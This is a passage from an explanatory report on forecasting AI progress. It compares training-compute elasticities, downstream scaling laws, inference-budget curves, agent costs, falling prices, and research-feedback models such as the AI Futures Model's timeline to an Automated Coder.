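### Does tenfold compute bring threefold or fivefold horizons?

With an elasticity of 0.454, using ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. Lengthening the horizon from 27 hours to a month through compute alone would take about 55 times as much training compute.

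A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, estimated a much larger effect. It matched METR's horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fitted a line on logarithmic axes. The slope was 0.694, so tenfold compute was associated with a horizon about 4.9 times as long (10^0.694).

The two figures answer different questions. The Llama and Qwen comparison holds algorithms fixed. The forum regression compares models released years apart, and the later models usually had both more compute and better algorithms. The author gives an example: Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. A regression on compute alone credits compute with whatever rises alongside it, so it estimates

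slope = γ · (1 + s)

where s is the slope of log A against log C across the models in the sample. If γ is 0.454, a slope of 0.694 implies an s of 0.53. Models with ten times the compute then also had algorithms about 3.4 times as efficient (10^0.53). The compute accounts for a 2.8-fold increase in the horizon and the algorithms for a further 1.7-fold, which together make the 4.9.

Forecasters who apply the fivefold figure to a developer choosing between a small and a large training run this month will overstate the benefit of the large one. Those who apply it to future compute growth and then add a separate allowance for better algorithms, such as the 3.5-fold a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, will count the algorithms twice. The post's own extrapolation has a related problem. The post puts the limit of foreseeable hardware at about 10^31 FLOP, enough for a horizon of 2.5 months,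 calculates that 100-year tasks would need 10^35, and concludes that a system capable of them would require breakthroughs that break the trend. But the fitted line already includes improvements in algorithms as compute grows. With algorithms frozen, going from 2.5 months to 100 years would take almost six orders of magnitude of compute instead of four.

The fit was also loose, with an R² of 0.73, and the horizon correlated more closely with release date than with compute. One respondent pointed out that METR had chosen mainly frontier models, and that compute would probably predict better in a sample of efficiently trained models of all sizes. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for several leading models, including o1, o3 and Claude 4 Opus. Using only GPT models gave a better fit and a slope of 0.509, meaning the horizon grew 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. That is close to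 the Llama and Qwen result, but it comes from four data points.

Another commenter objected to combining all training compute into a single number. DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with extensive reinforcement learning (RL), lie above a line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a unit of compute used for RL raises the horizon by a different amount than a unit used for pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text, then the slope depends on how compute is divided between the two. Data from the years when pretraining dominated would then be a poor guide to how horizons grow as RL's share increases.

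### From predictable loss to task success

The best-known scaling laws predict loss, a model's average error in guessing the next token. Forecasting which tasks a model will complete also requires predicting success from loss, and that prediction is less reliable.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions of both kinds. For loss, OpenAI fitted

L(C) = a · C^b + c

to smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The constant c is the error that remains however much compute the developer spends. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it matched the final loss closely.

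OpenAI also registered predictions of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, before training ended. This time it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

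The method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because a success rate of zero has no logarithm and a very low one takes a huge number of attempts to estimate. This makes month-long projects hard to forecast, since current models may never complete one. Some results also went against the trend in smaller models. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, models had been doing worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

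A year later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced loss with a capability score. They collected benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families and found that a single underlying factor explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family, that factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9):

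capability = θ · log C + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. The relationship between capability and performance on harder tasks is the same for every family. Ruan and colleagues fitted this relationship using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

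This is strong evidence that simple benchmarks predict complex tasks, but weaker evidence for forecasting from compute. The prediction for GPT-4 used GPT-4's own scores on the simple benchmarks, which can't be measured until the model exists. Forecasting an unreleased model from its compute would also require knowing its family's θ and ν, which change as methods improve.

### Can compute predict benchmark scores?

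The usual method, described in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), first fits loss to compute, then fits benchmark scores to loss. The second stage often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, declined, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend.

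The relationship also depended on details that seem unimportant. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed the ranking of two training datasets. CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's. However, the 39% figure includes only tasks that fit a straight line after a simple transformation. A task that follows an S-curve is classed as unpredictable, even though a forecaster with data from its early rise could extrapolate it.

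The most important condition may be that the training data stays the same. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss tracks capability even when researchers change a model's size, architecture or tokenizer, provided they keep the same pretraining data. Developers preparing a large run can hold their data fixed, but someone forecasting the models of 2030 can't assume the data will stay the same, because developers keep changing it.

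Apple researchers avoided loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, argue that a two-stage forecast compounds the errors of both stages. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here A is a constant for each benchmark, unrelated to algorithmic efficiency. If a model answers half the questions correctly and α is 0.3, multiplying compute by ten halves −log Q and raises accuracy to 71%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 84%. The curve can follow the S-shape seen on many benchmarks, and it can't exceed 100%.

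Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, which contains science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. All the runs had the same ratio of training text to parameters and the same mixture of data, so the result applies to a developer scaling up its own training recipe.

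Forecasts from training compute become less accurate as they extrapolate further. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* using Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They hid the model trained with the most compute and predicted its success on GSM8K from models trained with less, varying the upper limit on those models' compute. Predictions became reliable only when the largest of these models was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When each model had 10,000 attempts at every problem, the factor shrank to about 30. A formula based on how likely the models were to produce a correct reference solution had stable parameters over five orders of magnitude, but its final predictions were about as accurate as those from compute.

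The forecast of a one-month horizon in 2033 can be compared with that hundredfold range. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have to grow 73-fold to reach a month. If R&D compute and the horizon keep growing at equal rates, compute would also have to grow about 73-fold. That is within the range of Schaeffer and colleagues and well beyond that of Krajewski and colleagues, but both studies held the training recipe fixed.

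Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined what happens when training recipes change. They used about 7,000 open models from 2022 to 2026, including versions that developers trained further after pretraining. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, which shows what good methods can achieve with that much compute. They then checked whether each period's curve held in the next.

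On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, the curve kept rising, so the same compute produced higher scores at later dates. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the increase may come from developers training small models on more text, since the comparison holds the number of parameters fixed but not the compute.

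The stability on the four benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the periods lasted three months, and Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. A baseline that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, against 2.2 for the compute curve. In a more demanding later check on 2,400 additional models, released up to March 2026, the older curves still marked the upper limit of performance on nearly everything except mathematics. Compute therefore seems to predict knowledge better than reasoning, which is a problem for forecasts of METR's horizon because its tasks depend heavily on reasoning.

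More flexible methods can reduce the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But it needs results from a training run already under way, so it is more useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run than to anyone forecasting models several years ahead.

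*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), the study closest to METR's tasks, tested agents that use software tools. It generated artificial training environments and varied the amount and composition of the training data, including the number of apps and the complexity of their data. A formula based only on the amount of data mispredicted the success rates of the largest runs by an average of 17 percentage points. Adding composition to the formula cut the error to 3 points and let it predict performance at up to 16 times the compute. More varied apps and more complex data raised the ceiling on agents' performance, so a forecaster who knew only the size of a training run would have missed much of what determined its result.

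## The case for forecasting from inference budgets

A trained model usually succeeds at a task more often when a user allows it more tokens, attempts or time. Its capability is therefore a curve of success rate against inference budget, called the inference response curve, rather than one fixed level. A benchmark score is a single point on that curve. Forecasters who take this view consider a prediction such as "AI will complete month-long projects by 2028" incomplete unless it includes the budget for each project.

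A larger inference budget can raise measured capability as much as most of a year's progress does. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives 80% time horizons for the best models on a suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks. The horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Even at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a sevenfold increase takes about ten months.

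The effect of inference budget is also easier to isolate than the effects of release date and training compute, which tend to rise together. An evaluator can run one model at ten budgets without changing its training, algorithms or release date. Any difference in the results then comes from the budget or from chance.

### Four ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. This alone can soon stop helping. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, peaks at about that level, according to published results.

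An agent can also work for longer. It writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, until the record of its work is too long for it to read at once. In these tests, once the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced older parts with a summary. A single run could then use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

Retries are a third way to use an inference budget. McFadyen and colleagues let each model submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 90% of the gain came within three submissions. Models that failed there mostly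 began repeating themselves long before they ran out of tokens.

In both conditions, a task counted as solved if any submission was right. This makes the runs without feedback look better than they would in practice, because a real user would not know which of a dozen answers to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in those runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

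The fourth way is to run several independent attempts in parallel and select the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The user still has to find the successful attempt, which is easy if software can test the answer and hard if the task is to write a business strategy.

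McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short parallel attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on questions that a model can answer without a long series of actions. It raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. Newer models gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts.

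### Why success rises with the logarithm of spending

In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens helped about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, although the second step took ten times as many additional tokens.

The overall curve is smooth because tasks differ in how many tokens they need. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that, on a given task, the number of tokens an agent uses before it succeeds varies little from run to run. Success on any one task therefore goes from rare to common over a narrow range of budgets, and that range differs from task to task.

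Suppose that a model can solve a share r of the tasks if its budget is large enough. Suppose also that these tasks need between b₁ and b₂ tokens and lie evenly between those limits on a logarithmic scale. For a budget B in that range,

success rate = r · (log B − log b₁) / (log b₂ − log b₁)

If r is 80% and the tasks need between 10,000 and 100 million tokens, each tenfold increase in the budget adds 20 percentage points. At 100 million tokens the curve flattens at 80%, and the remaining tasks require a better model.

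AISI's data support the idea that agents can complete longer tasks with larger token budgets. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. That number rose with the time humans needed, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that took humans ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives rounder figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures imply much steeper growth than the fitted exponent, so the two methods would give very different budgets for a month-long project.

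The logarithmic pattern also depends on which tasks evaluators choose. METR's evenly spread task lengths tend to produce a steady rise. A benchmark of only one-hour tasks would produce a curve with one steep step, so a forecaster can't apply the slope from one benchmark to a different kind of work.

The narrow range for each task also explains why one long attempt can beat several short ones. If a task takes about 5 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million will all fail, while one attempt of 10 million can succeed. The two approaches would do equally well if the agent were equally likely to succeed at every moment. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten attempts overtook one only at total budgets of 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, but from about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam.

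### Measured curves

McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment tested three generations of models from each of OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback and five without. The table compares success at the typical budget in published evaluations, or the upper end where those budgets vary, with success at the largest budget in the experiment. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

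| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

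TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, has more room for improvement than it first seems to. Its budget rose by only 37%, and its gain per tenfold increase in budget is closer to those of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. All six models' scores were still rising at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model's score had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

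These averages hide large differences between models. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have spreads of about 11 and 10 points, nearly as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems. All the runs used the same simple agent software, so a flat curve could mean that the model has reached its limit or that the software does not help it use the extra tokens.

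The cyber tests extend to larger budgets. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two long simulated exercises. Scores rose with the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau. AISI estimates that one of the exercises would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

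McFadyen and colleagues later tested five models on the same 20-hour exercise with up to 100 million tokens, and two of the curves flattened. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stalled at a low level, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off with few steps left to complete. A flat curve can therefore mean that a task is beyond the model or that the model has almost finished the test.

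Newer models tended to gain more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of improvement across six benchmarks. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six, solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four. Despite these average gains, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

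Because newer models make better use of extra tokens, the inference budget affects the growth rate of a capability trend as well as its level. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the smaller budget gave a doubling time of six months, the larger one would give less than four. Forecasters who extrapolate from release dates are therefore also choosing a budget, even if they don't state it.

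### The cost of an hour of agent work

Tokens cost money, so an agent may be able to do a job long before anyone would pay for it to do so. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of time horizon against cost per task. He divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. If an agent spends $20 on a task that takes people two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes.

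Each model has a budget at which this hourly cost is lowest, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1% below the sweet spot and by less than 1% above it. Ord also marks a saturation point, where 1% more spending adds only a tenth as much to the horizon as at the sweet spot. Ord acknowledges that the one-tenth cutoff is arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves begin to look flat.

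At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were much higher on longer tasks. Grok 4's cost rose from 40 cents an hour to $13 at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, and failed half of them.

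The dollar figures are uncertain because METR seems to have estimated the OpenAI models' prices based on an older model, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. An error in price would move a model's whole curve sideways without changing its shape, so the steep rise in GPT-5's hourly cost is better established than the comparison with human wages. Some curves also jump at the end because the models did not give their answers until the last moment.

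Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. He calls this moderate evidence that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend, but the comparison covers only a few models and has no fitted trend line. METR's total spending can't make up for this lack of data, because METR deliberately runs models well past the point where their results stop improving. How much of the past growth in horizons came from larger budgets is a separate question.

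### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can reach a given score by training a larger model or by letting a smaller one use more compute on each task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute to reach the same score. MIRI notes that this is in line with an estimate that Villalobos and Atkinson published in 2023, before reasoning models became common.

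The better choice depends on how much people will use the model. Suppose one training run costs $1 billion and produces a model that does a task for 10 cents. A run with a tenth of the compute costs $100 million, but its model costs $2.50 per task. The smaller run saves $900 million upfront but costs $2.40 more per task, so it is cheaper overall only up to 375 million tasks. A popular service would pass that number quickly, but a laboratory with a few hundred research problems to solve would not.

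The exchange rate is an average, and it doesn't hold on hard tasks. MIRI found that performance flattened beyond some number of tokens for models from every period it examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Larger models gained more per token on long, difficult tasks, while smaller ones gained more on easy tasks. If a small model's performance flattens at 40%, more inference compute won't raise it to 60%.

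In practice, some tasks are out of reach even when the chance of success is above zero. If an attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, a user would need about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At $10 an attempt, that costs about $7 million, even if checking the answers is free and perfectly accurate. The largest trained model might have a one-in-ten chance per attempt at the same task.

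*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument about AI research. It separates the share of research tasks that an AI can do from the amount of work the AI gets out of each unit of compute. Many economic models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform one exceptional researcher. With the paper's parameters, an AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute, because humans still have to do the rest. This limit follows from the paper's assumptions that the tasks depend on one another and that an AI either can or can't do each one. The measured curves are less clear-cut, but they also flatten at different heights for different models.

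A response curve can show what today's model would do with ten times the budget. The main weakness of forecasting from budgets alone is that it can't show which new tasks the next model will be able to do. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* concludes that these tasks are hard to predict from older models.

### A forecast for a $10 task

AISI's two horizons are enough for a simple forecast. If the horizon H follows a power law in the number of tokens B, then

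H = 2 hours × (B / 2.5 million)^ε

The horizon grew sevenfold when the budget grew twentyfold, so the elasticity ε is log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65. Suppose a user pays $1 per million tokens, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Tokens per task | Cost per task | 80% horizon | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $2.50 | 2 hours (measured) | $1.25 |
| 10 million | $10 | 4.9 hours | $2.00 |
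| 50 million | $50 | 14 hours (measured) | $3.60 |
| 200 million | $200 | 34 hours | $5.80 |

The forecast for a $10 budget is therefore a horizon of about five hours, which is fairly safe because it lies between two measurements. The $200 forecast holds only if the curve continues at the same slope, and it might flatten well before that budget. Since ε is less than 1, each further hour of work costs more than the last, as Ord found for models past their sweet spots.

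Measuring the curve takes a lot of compute. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* made five runs at each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to 27 billion tokens. The paper also reports a fit of its statistical model to just 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, for a total of at most 20 million. This was enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, though that is easier than predicting the score each would reach at the full budget.

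A forecast for next year also requires estimates of how much users will be willing to spend on each task and how new models will change the response curve. Forecasters can easily count the same progress twice when they estimate the change in the curve.

### Falling prices and double counting

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

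Prices in that example fell much faster than average. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. A reader, Nils H. Lehr, objected in the comments that AI companies are selling at a loss, so part of the fall may reflect investors' subsidies instead of cheaper technology.

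Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics problems. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its confidence interval includes no decline.

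To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with public weights. Many companies can host these models, so competition keeps their prices close to cost. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold yearly decline in price to better algorithms.

Almost none of the fall in capability-adjusted prices comes from existing models getting cheaper. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. Adjusted for capability, prices per token fell by about 40% a year, entirely because new models offered more capability at similar prices. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when important new models entered the market.

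Zhu's 40% figure is far below Epoch AI's 13-fold fall partly because Zhu averages over every model on sale, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest model at each score. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, which is too few to contradict the 13-fold estimate.

The double counting is easiest to see if the earlier formula includes time. Let B now be the budget in dollars and t the date in years:

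log H = a + ε · log B + c · t

Here c is the yearly improvement at a fixed budget. To hold H constant as t rises by one year, log B must fall by c/ε. If F is the factor by which the cost of a given capability falls each year, then log F = c/ε, which gives

c = ε · log F

The falling cost F and the improvement c are therefore two measures of the same progress. With F at 13 and ε at 0.65, the horizon for a fixed budget grows each year by a factor of 13^0.65, or about 5.3.

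The user in the earlier example has $10 per task and a horizon of 4.9 hours. If the user keeps the same model for a year and its price falls by 7%, the horizon rises only to about 5.1 hours. If the user instead switches to the best model available for $10, and the 13-fold rate applies to this kind of work, the horizon rises to about 26 hours. A forecaster who gets 26 hours from falling prices and then multiplies by another 5.3 for better models counts the new models twice and predicts 138 hours.

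Even the 26-hour forecast is rough, because it combines price declines measured mainly on exam questions and games with horizons measured on cyber tasks. With the five- to tenfold decline that Gundlach and colleagues report, the same calculation gives 14 to 22 hours. The calculation also assumes that ε stays constant, although AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

Falling prices are more useful for predicting when an existing capability will become affordable than for predicting when a new one will appear. New capabilities often arrive at a high price. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching older scores fell. Suppose a model first completes a type of task for $1,000, and most buyers will pay only $10. If the price fell 13-fold a year, they would wait about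 22 months. If it fell fivefold a year, they would wait nearly three years.

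## The case for models that add research effort and AI feedback

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Extrapolations from release dates, training compute or inference budgets do not model that contribution separately. If AI's share of the work grows, algorithms could improve faster than past trends suggest, even if developers buy no more chips than planned.

Whitfill and colleagues leave this feedback loop out of their forecast, but other forecasters try to model it. They treat algorithmic progress as the output of research, estimate the human labor, AI labor and experimental compute that go into that research, and account for how better algorithms improve the AI labor.

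### From brain comparisons to automated research

These models grew out of attempts to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. The AI Futures Project recounts the history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Early forecasters estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs. Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain. Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent training compute and projected when developers would have enough. The median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

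Epoch AI's Direct Approach replaced the brain with a scaling law for text:

loss = E + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The closer the loss gets to E, the more text a judge needs to tell the AI's writing from a human expert's. The forecaster chooses a length of text and calculates the training compute at which the AI could pass for a human expert over that length. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for this length, based on the length of a scientific manuscript. With these exponents, a text 100 times as long requires about 10^13 times as much training compute.

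Neither method accounted for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added this feedback by dividing AI research and chip design into many tasks. It estimated the increase in effective compute needed for AI to go from doing 20% of those tasks to doing all of them. Each newly automated task adds to research, which improves algorithmic efficiency. That raises effective compute, which allows more tasks to be automated. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s.

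Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI extended the loop to the whole economy in *GATE* (2025). As AI automates work, output rises and investors can spend more on chips, although adjustment costs limit how fast they can build. GATE therefore calculates compute growth, which most other forecasts assume. Its median settings give human-level AI in 2034.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the brain comparison with METR's time horizon. The first milestone in their model is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff. Its inputs include projections of that developer's compute and human workforce, and the model assigns fixed shares of the compute to training, experiments and running AI coders.

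The first step estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The model simulates a history in which only humans did AI research, which gives a level of effective compute for each date. Replacing the dates in METR's time horizon trend with these levels gives a trend of time horizon against effective compute. The forecaster extends that trend to the time horizon at which AI could supposedly replace human coders and reads off the effective compute. The original version uses the time horizon only in this step.

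Next, the model estimates the share of coding tasks that AI can automate before that point. This share follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute and reaches 100% at the level just calculated. The forecaster also fits the curve to the current speed-up from AI.

If AI does half the coding tasks almost instantly and the human coders all move to the rest, total coding labor rises about 2.8-fold under the model's default settings. The model then takes roughly the square root of that, about 1.7-fold, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. Experimental compute limits the gain further, since faster coders still have to wait for experiments to run.

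The final step multiplies the resulting rate of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting them:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

effective compute = training compute × S

S is algorithmic efficiency, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues borrowed the same equation from Charles Jones, but their version used only experimental compute where this one uses research effort. Higher effective compute automates more coding and improves the AI's taste, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. Lifland's median settings implied that this feedback was still weak at the end of 2025, with AI speeding up algorithmic research by only 10%.

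Once AI does all the coding, further acceleration depends mainly on research taste. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and that AI taste keeps improving beyond the human range. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so sustained acceleration also needs more compute or better coding.

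### How one input moves the date

The date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on the required horizon and on whether later doublings get easier. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect them to get easier, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The table shows how many months AI would take to reach the required horizon, using a simplified calculation that starts from an 80% horizon of one hour and assumes steady growth in effective compute.

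| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | First takes 5.5 months, each later one 10% less than the last | Every doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 60 | 38 | 44 |
| 3 working years | 69 | 40 | 50 |
| 125 working years | 99 | 47 | 72 |

If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of one adds more than three years to the forecast. The same change adds nine months if the doubling time shrinks, because the horizon then becomes infinite after 55 months whatever the requirement. Kokotajlo reported a similar effect in the full model. His settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029. Switching to a plain exponential moved the date to 2034, and an exponential with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

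One reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that the argument for successive doublings of METR's time horizon getting shorter concerns only how effective compute translates into that unit. The horizon might rise sharply while the compute needed to automate coding stays the same, and then the earlier date would be an artifact of the unit. The project replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. That reply depends on knowing how long a horizon is long enough, and the project later conceded that perhaps no finite horizon would be.

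The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Changes to the equations can matter even more than new data. With median settings, the project's earlier model for *AI 2027* predicted a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted December 2031. About two years of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old model ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug that exaggerated early speed-ups. Slower projected growth in compute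 and staff added about a year, as did counting experimental compute as an input. Revised parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend, accounted for the rest.

Later in 2026 the project added a method that avoids choosing a horizon. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

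months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

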